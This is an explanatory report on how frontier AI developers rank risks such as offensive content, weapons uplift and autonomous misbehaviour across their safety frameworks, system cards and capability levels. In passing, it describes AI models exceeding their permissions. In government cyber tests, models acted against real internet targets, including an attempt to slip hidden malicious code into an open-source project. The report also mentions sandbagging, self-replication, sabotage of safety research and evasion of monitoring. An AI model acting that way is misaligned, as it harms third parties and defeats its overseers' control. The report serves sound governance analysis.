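# How frontier AI developers rank unlike risks, and what the rankings communicate

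## The documents and the risks they compare

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since late 2023 they have published documents about the dangers of their own products. These dangers have little in common. A chatbot may write something hateful, help a would-be terrorist make a weapon or, while working unsupervised on someone's computers, break into a system that nobody asked it to touch. Developers treat all of these as safety risks, but some can stop a release and others get a score in a table. That amounts to a ranking, though developers rarely call it one, and its meaning depends a good deal on the kind of document it comes from.

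### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and by mid-2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. Under these policies, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it or, in some cases, before developing it further. Such a rule is a gate, meaning that it applies regardless of results elsewhere. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation,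 and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Frameworks change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July 2026. OpenAI has had two frameworks since May 2026, when it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the older framework was still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was revising it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

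A system card comes out with a model and reports the developer's safety tests and conclusions. By then the company has already decided to release the model, so the card mainly explains that decision to outsiders. Cards cover a wider range of risks than frameworks do, and they are the main place where everyday and catastrophic harms appear close together. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for example, gives the models' capability levels in biology and cybersecurity and, a paragraph later, discusses tests for disallowed content and mental health.

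The risk report is the newest of the three documents. Anthropic introduced it in February 2026 as a periodic assessment of the risk from all its models and safeguards together, and committed to a new one every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic confined the first report to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Company experts draft the report, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide any resulting plans for development or deployment. Anthropic must also explain in the report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

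Developers write all three kinds of document about themselves. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed risk reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and hoped other companies would adopt them, but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Governments have started to build on that self-reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on public bodies to check. New York and Illinois have similar schemes. A regulator may therefore read a comparison of risks that a developer first made to set its own priorities.

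### Offensive content, weapons uplift and autonomous misbehaviour

This report uses three examples throughout. Offensive content (hateful, harassing or sexual material) stands for everyday harms, which are frequent and usually limited in each case. Weapons uplift is the extra help a model gives someone trying to make or use a weapon, compared with other available means. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes uplift in general as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. Autonomous misbehaviour is harmful action that a model takes without any user asking for it. Developers discuss it under "misalignment" and "loss of control", and OpenAI's governance framework counts as loss of control any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

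| | Offensive content | Weapons uplift | Autonomous misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Routine in a mass-market product | A large attack would be very rare | Minor cases recur; a catastrophe has yet to happen |
| Severity of one case | Usually limited | Up to millions of deaths | From a nuisance to lasting loss of human control |
| Reversibility | Often partial: a host can delete a message, though distress may last | None for the dead | Depends on whether anyone notices in time |
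| Who is harmed | The user, or the person or group under attack | Mostly people who never used the model | Users, the developer, outside firms; at the extreme, everyone |
| Evidence | Direct counts of bad replies | Proxies for a step towards an attack | Incidents, and tests that a model may recognise as tests |

The table makes the comparison look a little cleaner than it is, because each column covers a range of cases. People tend to picture typical cases of offensive content but the worst cases of weapons uplift. Yet a sustained harassment campaign can ruin a life, and most of the weapons help a model could give would not lead to an attack. Ranking risks by their typical cases may produce a different order from ranking them by their worst cases, and developers do not always state which they use.

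Reversibility is an odd property in the third column because it may depend on whether anyone notices the harm. Anthropic's policy describes a model's sabotage irreversibly raising the odds of a later catastrophe, and adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. If that is right, the severity of autonomous misbehaviour depends partly on how well the developer monitors its models, unlike the death toll of a chemical attack that has already begun.

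The risks differ most in the evidence available for them. To study offensive content, a tester can send a model thousands of prompts and count the bad replies, although the count doesn't measure how much harm each reply does. Nobody can run the corresponding experiment for weapons. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, lists the substitutes: red-teaming (experts try to get dangerous help from the model), uplift trials (which compare how people do at a task with and without the model) on a virology protocol and a catastrophic biology scenario, and automated tests. An uplift trial measures one step toward a weapon, and developers have to infer the remaining steps to casualties.

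In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum called the risks of autonomous misbehaviour "entirely novel", without the historical precedents that exist for weapons and cyberattacks. That was fair at the time but is now only partly true. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues record that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites a security incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as a sign of growing risk. A month later, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI released six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour that it had seen in its models over the previous six months. There is now a record of small cases, but nobody has the data to determine what they imply about the chance of a very large one.

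### Likelihood, severity and the scales that measure them

Likelihood is the chance that a harm occurs in a given period or, for harms that recur, the expected number of occurrences. Severity is how bad one occurrence is. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size, or *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …, where *p* is probability and *h* is size. In its governance framework, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when judging the risk that remains after safeguards, but it gives no formula for combining them.

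In an invented example, with harm in arbitrary units, a model writes 2 million hateful messages a year and each does 0.001 units of harm, for a total of 2,000. The yearly chance of a weapons attack is 1 in 10,000, and an attack would do 10 million units of harm, so the expected harm is 1,000, half that of the messages. If the chance of an attack is instead 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 10,000, five times that of the messages. Nobody has a test that could tell those two probabilities apart. The figure of 0.001 is even less certain, because it depends on a judgment about how many insults are as bad as one death. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates of frontier AI risk are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, and that where figures exist they often come from consulting experts, because there is little historical data.

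Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds to what would exist without its models. In the earlier example, the attack had a chance of 1 in 10,000. Without this developer, the chance might still be 0.8 in 10,000, and users might get 1.9 million of the 2 million messages from other companies' models. The developer would then add 200 units of expected harm through weapons and 100 through messages. Weapons therefore rank above offensive content by marginal harm, the reverse of their order by total harm.

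How risky a model appears depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares the help a model gives to would-be weapon makers with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that its own systems look less risky once one accounts for the other AI systems that exist anyway. According to the Forum, a fixed baseline may handicap a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and a moving one permits "risk creep", in which the accepted level of risk drifts upwards. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve any risk report in which marginal analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

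The running examples also use different baselines. Weapons uplift is, by definition, the help a model gives beyond what the user could get elsewhere. A count of how often a model writes hateful text ignores what the user could have found elsewhere. The two results are therefore different quantities, even when a developer reports them in the same system card.

The arithmetic above needs a ratio scale, such as deaths or dollars, which has a true zero and on which "twice as much" is meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only order, and the gaps between its steps have no defined size. OpenAI's governance framework sorts cyber capability into three ordinal tiers. At Tier 1, a model offers roughly what public sources do, or some technical help with known methods. At Tier 2, it removes bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Tier 3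 is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI could renumber the tiers 1, 5 and 40 without losing information, so an average or a product of tier numbers has no meaning. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats have their own three tiers, and the shared number doesn't show that Tier 2 there is as grave as Tier 2 in cyber.

### Four ways of ordering risks

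Developers put risks in order by four practices, usually without stating an order.

Frontier AI developers apply their strictest rules to some risks and not others. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which it chooses using criteria such as severity and irreversibility. Anthropic limits its strictest policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. This sorts risks into two groups without ranking them within either group. OpenAI makes one small exception in a footnote, prioritizing biology tests over chemistry tests because biological threats could do more harm.

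The documents assign capability levels, which are named steps that describe what a model can do in one domain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated the company's new models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. Two months later, the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced OpenAI's first model at the next level up, Critical, in cybersecurity.

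They also give risk ratings, which are verbal judgements of the risk that remains after safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A model can reach a high capability level in a domain and still get a low risk rating there, because the rating takes safeguards into account while the capability level describes what the model can do.

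Finally, developers decide what to report first and at what length. OpenAI opened the Astra overview with a numbered list of the most important things to know about the launch, with cyber capability first. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, observes that Anthropic typically opens its system cards with the assessment of severe-risk capabilities, while OpenAI closes with it. Length is an even weaker sign than order of how a developer ranks risks. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, Anthropic worked out the misalignment risk more formally than the other two. That could reflect the size of the risk, how hard it is to argue about, or which team had a risk model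 ready.

Developers seldom publish a single list of risks ordered by gravity. The Astra list comes close, but it ranks facts about a launch. Most statements about how a company ranks its risks are therefore inferred from these four practices, which can imply different rankings even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, and its tendency to undermine safeguards, among "Research Categories", a tier below the risks the company tracks most closely. OpenAI's governance framework, written for regulators a year later, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

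## Which risks get the strictest treatment, and why

A developer makes its biggest distinction between risks before anyone tests a model, when it decides which ones its safety framework will cover. Covered risks get thresholds, dedicated tests and sometimes a condition the model must meet before release. The developer may still assign a research team to other risks, set rules for users and spend several pages of a system card on them, but anyone who wants to hold back a release because of them has no standing rule to invoke.

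Listing a risk in a safety framework commits some companies to more than others. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the High level in a tracked area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Anthropic once made a similar commitment about its own models. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has instead set out, for each listed threat, both the company's own plans and stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development where necessary if it has a clear lead in highly capable models.

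### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's rules for admission date from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. They may change in the current revision, which began after the Astra model neared the top cybersecurity level, as Constantin reported. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
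- *Measurable*: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could reach thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
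- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria for the strictest treatment. Its 2025 announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, called them established areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards.

The Research Categories rank below them and cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy (carrying out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction), sandbagging (doing worse on tests than in real use), autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself and gaining resources), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It promises to develop threat models and better tests for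 them. Some also affect releases indirectly, because if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area, OpenAI plans to also require a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI therefore factors autonomous misbehaviour into its decisions mainly once a model has become dangerous in some other way.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to this tier in the same revision, though it can hardly have done so because the harm would be too small. The company cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and secrecy, since so much of the knowledge is classified that outsiders cannot fully study how a model might help. The physical barriers reduce the risk by making it less likely that a model's help leads to a bomb, while secrecy only limits what OpenAI can find out about the risk.

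It is puzzling that OpenAI puts self-improvement in the higher tier. One reason it gives for putting a capability in the lower tier is that the capability causes no direct harm and matters only because it could weaken protections against other risks. Faster AI research doesn't kill anyone directly either, but OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks would appear faster than it could oversee them. It justified the higher tier partly by saying that self-improvement has its own evaluations, while the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were not yet mature. The state of the research seems to have counted at least as much as the directness of the harm.

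### How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta choose

Anthropic's criteria work more like weights than a checklist. An appendix to its February *Risk Report* (2026) explains how the company picks its threat models, the specific ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and where AI clearly adds to what other technology already makes possible. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or mild, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Biological attacks by small groups have been rare, so weapons uplift presumably qualifies under that exception. Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether early warning signs would be hard to get.

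A footnote to the first of these criteria introduces "expected" damages, which means the same thing as expected harm. Anthropic says it sometimes roughly estimates this quantity and at other times reasons informally about which threats would score highly, but the appendix contains no estimates.

The report gives part of the arithmetic for sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Suppose a global catastrophe has probability *p* and size *H*. A model that tampers with safety research, and so raises that probability by half, adds 0.5*pH*, or half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself. This assumes the sabotage takes place. If the chance of it were 1 in 10, the addition would fall to 0.05*pH*. Anthropic discusses that chance separately, under likelihood. It also favours working on sabotage to gain early experience with problems it expects to face later. This is a good reason to start now, but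 it doesn't show how large the risk is.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's criteria have opposite effects on the ranking of poorly understood risks. OpenAI keeps a risk out of its top tier if there are no good tests for it, while Anthropic treats a lack of early warning as a reason to list a risk, because prevention then matters more. Tests and warning signs differ, but a danger that no test can track will often give little warning. Anthropic keeps the development of novel chemical and biological weapons among its priorities while calling it "an inherently uncertain threat model".

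Google DeepMind (2025) organises its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels and says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. In September 2025 it sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. DeepMind uses "tracked" for a capability level, whereas OpenAI uses it for a whole area of risk. Meta's 2025 framework started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the capabilities that could produce them, and OpenAI credits it with helping to shape the five criteria.

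For OpenAI and Anthropic, the choices come out as follows.

| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's governance framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Covered, with tiers | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Covered, threat models unfinished | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Covered, with tiers | No threshold |
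| Automated AI research | Tracked | Covered under loss of control | Threshold |
| Autonomous misbehaviour | Research | Covered, with exploratory tiers | Threshold |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Outside | Covered, without tiers | No threshold |
| Everyday harms | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Only biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research have a firm place in all three documents.

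### Failing a single criterion

OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five criteria, so strength on one can't make up for failure on another. Suppose, as an invented example, that one risk has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and good tests exist for it. A second risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1 million people, and no test tracks it. The expected deaths are 100 a year for the first and 1,000 for the second. If the two are otherwise alike, OpenAI's rule admits the smaller risk and excludes the larger.

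There is still a decent argument for the measurability criterion, because a promise to stop when a model reaches a certain ability is empty if nobody can tell whether it has. On this reading, a Tracked Category is a risk that is both grave and suited to control by testing before release. Some of the Research Categories may be just as grave. OpenAI's announcement doesn't make this very clear, since it presents the five criteria as what makes a capability a priority to prepare for.

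Risks can also become harder to measure over time. In August 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic said that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability in an unreleased model. If OpenAI applied its measurability criterion literally, a risk could drop out of the top tier just as models became too capable for the tests to measure. OpenAI doesn't appear to do this. It says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. But that caution helps only with risks that already have a threshold. Limited evidence about a candidate risk, such as autonomous replication, is a reason to leave it in the lower tier.

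A harm fails the criterion about speed and remedy if it builds up slowly and society could in principle repair it, even if the total harm becomes very large.

Developers mainly respond to complaints about omissions by arguing that a short list leads to better protection. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their severity. Anthropic argues that extra focus on a few risks is more likely to produce robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" across many, and that these safeguards often carry over in part to other risks. Its policy includes one example, a plan to counter novel weapons by extending protections first built against known ones. But known and novel weapons are closely related problems. A filter for dangerous questions about pathogens would presumably do much less against manipulation, where there may be no single bad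 request to block.

Being on the short list doesn't guarantee good protection either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from the outside firms that supply Anthropic with human feedback ran without the filters that block biological misuse. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The episode could be a reason to keep the list short, since even a top priority got too little care, or a sign that focus achieves less than the company hopes. Either way, the argument from focus is about how many risks to list, and it can't settle whether manipulation or cyberattacks should be among them.

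### How much harm counts as severe or catastrophic

OpenAI's two frameworks set different thresholds for serious harm. The older Preparedness Framework requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses. An incident that killed 300 people would meet the governance framework's threshold but fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ.

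The lower figures follow California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's version includes only deaths, not serious injuries. SB 53 also limits the definition to cases where a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

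The EU's Code of Practice sets no such minimum death toll. It builds on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and so can include manipulation that causes no deaths. The Code singles out the same four categories that OpenAI's governance framework covers.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and sets no numerical threshold. It deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, such as one between 49 deaths and 51, but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a threat that Anthropic leaves out is really less than catastrophic.

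If the number of deaths and the dollar loss in a definition are equally bad, they imply an exchange rate between lives and money. Fifty deaths or $1 billion works out to $20 million a death. The Preparedness Framework's figures are looser. Reading them as 2,000 deaths or $200 billion gives $100 million a death, and other readings give anything from about $20 million to $500 million. Probably nobody intended a rate, and the figures look like round numbers picked separately, but they still affect which risks qualify. A cyberattack would usually meet such a definition through its financial damage, so raising the dollar figure alone would tend to exclude cyberattacks.

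The harm must also come from a single incident. If fraudsters used a model to take $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the legal figure, but it would qualify only if a regulator counted the whole campaign as one incident. The same condition excludes most everyday harms, however large their total.

### Persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks in its original framework in April 2025. The company said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as the state laws on tracing the origin of AI content that it had supported in Florida and California. It left persuasion to its Model Spec (its public rules for how models should behave), its limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The blogger Zvi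 Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies may disagree about how dangerous manipulation is, or they may agree about what it would do to a country but disagree about whether damage to institutions is a severe harm in itself. A definition of severe harm measured in deaths and dollars doesn't count a stolen election or a public that no longer trusts anything it reads, so manipulation scores close to zero unless it leads to violence or an economic crash.

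OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a category in its governance framework of May 2026, covering influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that could undermine democratic processes. But it gives the category no tiers and describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk of manipulation. It adds that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

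That is a reasonable view of many influence operations. The harm from a persuasive message depends on who sends it and how many people see it, and a tester can't observe either before release. But monitoring usually catches a campaign only after it has begun. OpenAI's main remedy has also changed little since 2025, when it relied partly on investigating misuse. The law moved manipulation to a different list, but OpenAI's models still have no manipulation threshold to pass.

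### Cyberattacks

OpenAI worries that automated cyberattacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It also worries that a model with strong cyber capability that can also act on its own for long periods might break through the sandboxes and monitoring that the company uses to control every other risk. Listing cyber capability as a risk has affected at least one release. In August 2026, before OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, Axios reported that the company was slowing the model's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

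The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks and that the company's August risk report has no chapter or rating for them. Yet it also calls cyber the biggest driver of change in the report, with effects on monitoring, data retention and the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

The report's material on cyber risk comes mainly from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, a model tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account to approve the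 change. These actions were the main reason for Anthropic's higher misalignment rating, so they appear in the report as autonomous misbehaviour, though a reader might well call them a cyber risk.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyber out of its core threat models. He says he understands the argument that cyber is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice. The argument does fit Anthropic's definition of catastrophe. An attack on a banking network could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, enough for OpenAI's list, without fundamentally destabilising global systems. The two companies could therefore treat cyberattacks differently even if they agreed on every forecast about them.

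The argument is weaker when cyberattacks contribute to other dangers, as when a model uses its hacking skills to disable monitoring. Under Anthropic's own criteria, a threat model gets credit if work on it would help with other priorities, so cyber has a good case for inclusion.

Anthropic does take cyber risk seriously outside its list. According to the security blog, it kept Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's offensive cyber abilities, and released Fable 5, which has identical weights, once broader blocking filters were ready. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic reports a range of cyber evaluations and concludes that its safeguards are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. In its threat intelligence report, it tracks real attackers and measures how much AI increases the speed, scale and depth of their work.

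Cyber risks lack the procedures that apply to listed threats. In every risk report, Anthropic must assess each listed threat and discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold. Its board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must record the change publicly. No cyber threshold required Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5, so it could decide differently about its next model without amending the policy.

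## What High and Critical capability levels compare

For each risk on its strictest list, a developer has to decide how capable a model must become before extra protections apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, and uses the same two names for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In November 2026 OpenAI placed a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at Critical in cybersecurity and at High in the other two areas, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Given how the framework defines these levels, the ratings provide very little support for the conclusion that hacking was the most dangerous thing the model could do.

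### How OpenAI defines the levels

A High capability significantly increases "existing risk vectors for severe harm", meaning it makes a known route to disaster easier or more common. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines both levels for each area.

| | High | Critical | Protections OpenAI lists at High |
|---|---|---|---|
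| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human intervention | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems alone, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
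| AI self-improvement | Matches giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Security controls |

In all three areas, OpenAI's policy at the Critical level is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

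In biology, the High and Critical levels differ in who gets help as well as how much. High is about helping a novice make a known threat, while Critical is mainly about helping an expert make a new one. A model could therefore improve at one and get worse at the other. Something like this happened on a small scale with GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz notes did slightly worse on the High-level biology tests and made a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. In cybersecurity, reaching Critical more clearly implies reaching High, since a model that can break into many hardened systems can presumably break into less secure ones.

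The baselines also differ. OpenAI measures help with biology against the tools available in 2021, and help with AI research against what its own researchers could do in 2024. Its cyber definitions have no baseline year. It also uses biology tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, so a model can reach High without any chemistry results.

To assign a level, OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score picked in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and gives it the best available tools. The Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards within the company, can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials, and then makes a judgment based on all the evidence.

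OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, as High in biology, a classification that depended heavily on judgment because the test results were mixed. Sol scored 55.5% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, above the indicative threshold of 31%, but 43.5% on a test about fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. Both thresholds approximate the performance of an expert at the 80th percentile.

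### Capability and the risk that remains

Capability levels don't account for safeguards. OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards in a separate internal Safeguards Report. When it revised the framework in 2025, it added that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, compared variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In a test about evading screening, variants with the full production safeguards refused every request, while an early variant with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A malicious user would have gotten very different amounts of help from these variants, yet OpenAI's level for the released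 model, High in biology, would describe the capability underlying all of them.

Journalists sometimes report a capability level as a risk level. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. Axios and Bloomberg both described this as a "high" risk in their headlines (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025; Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI's own wording does little to prevent this confusion, since its GPT-5.6 system card describes the models as "High capability in both Cybersecurity and Biological and Chemical risk".

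OpenAI treats a model as High when it can't rule that level out, so two models, or one model in two domains, can share the level even when the strength of the evidence is quite different.

### Testing a comparison by relabelling the scales

Measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent, has a test for whether High in biology can equal High in cybersecurity. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), classified scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, in *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), and later Fred Roberts, in *Measurement Theory* (1979), used this classification to count a numerical statement as meaningful only if no permitted relabelling changes whether it is true.

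Temperature is the usual example. If yesterday was 10 degrees Celsius and today is 20, today is warmer, and that is also true in Fahrenheit, where the two days are 50 and 68 degrees. But today's number is double yesterday's only in Celsius, so the doubling doesn't show that today is twice as warm.

The levels are ordered within each area, but that order doesn't determine how a level in one area compares with a level in another. If below High, High and Critical are numbered 1, 2 and 3, GPT-6.2 Astra gets 3 in cybersecurity and 2 in biology. Numbering the biology levels 10, 20 and 30 instead keeps their order, but the model then gets 3 in cybersecurity and 20 in biology, which reverses the comparison. The same change breaks ties. GPT-5.6 was High in both areas, so its numbers go from 2 and 2 to 2 and 20.

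The order of two models within a domain doesn't depend on which increasing numbers label the levels. GPT-6.2 Astra is above GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity whether the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 5 and 40. Let *f* be any relabelling of the cyber scale that keeps its order, and *g* any such relabelling of the biology scale. For two cyber levels *a* and *b*, *a* > *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) > *f*(*b*). If *b* is a biology level instead, the comparison becomes *f*(*a*) > *g*(*b*), which can be true or false depending on the labels, because *f* and *g* are chosen independently.

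The levels alone don't contain enough information to rank biological risk against cybersecurity risk. The two risks may still be unequal, and someone with decent estimates of expected harm could compare them.

They do allow some comparisons between whole models:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
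| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

Each model in the table is at least as high as the one above it in every column and higher in one. Relabeling the columns doesn't change this, so GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above GPT-6.2 Sol, which ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol. A hypothetical fourth model that was High in cybersecurity, Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement would also rank above GPT-5.6 Sol, but its levels wouldn't rank it above or below GPT-6.2 Sol. This makes the ranking a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. It ranks models by capability, and the riskiest model in use may be a less capable one with poor safeguards.

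### Whether common definitions tie the levels together

OpenAI could reasonably reply that the relabelling test works only if the scales are independent, so that one can be renumbered without changing the other. If two thermometers in different rooms both read in Celsius, whoever converts one to Fahrenheit has to convert the other, and the warmer room still has the higher reading. Likewise, if High and Critical have a fixed meaning across domains, then *f* and *g* must be the same, and Critical in cybersecurity does outrank High in biology. OpenAI appears to have attempted a common scale, since it wrote one general definition for each level, uses one definition of severe harm throughout, and attaches required safeguards to the levels.

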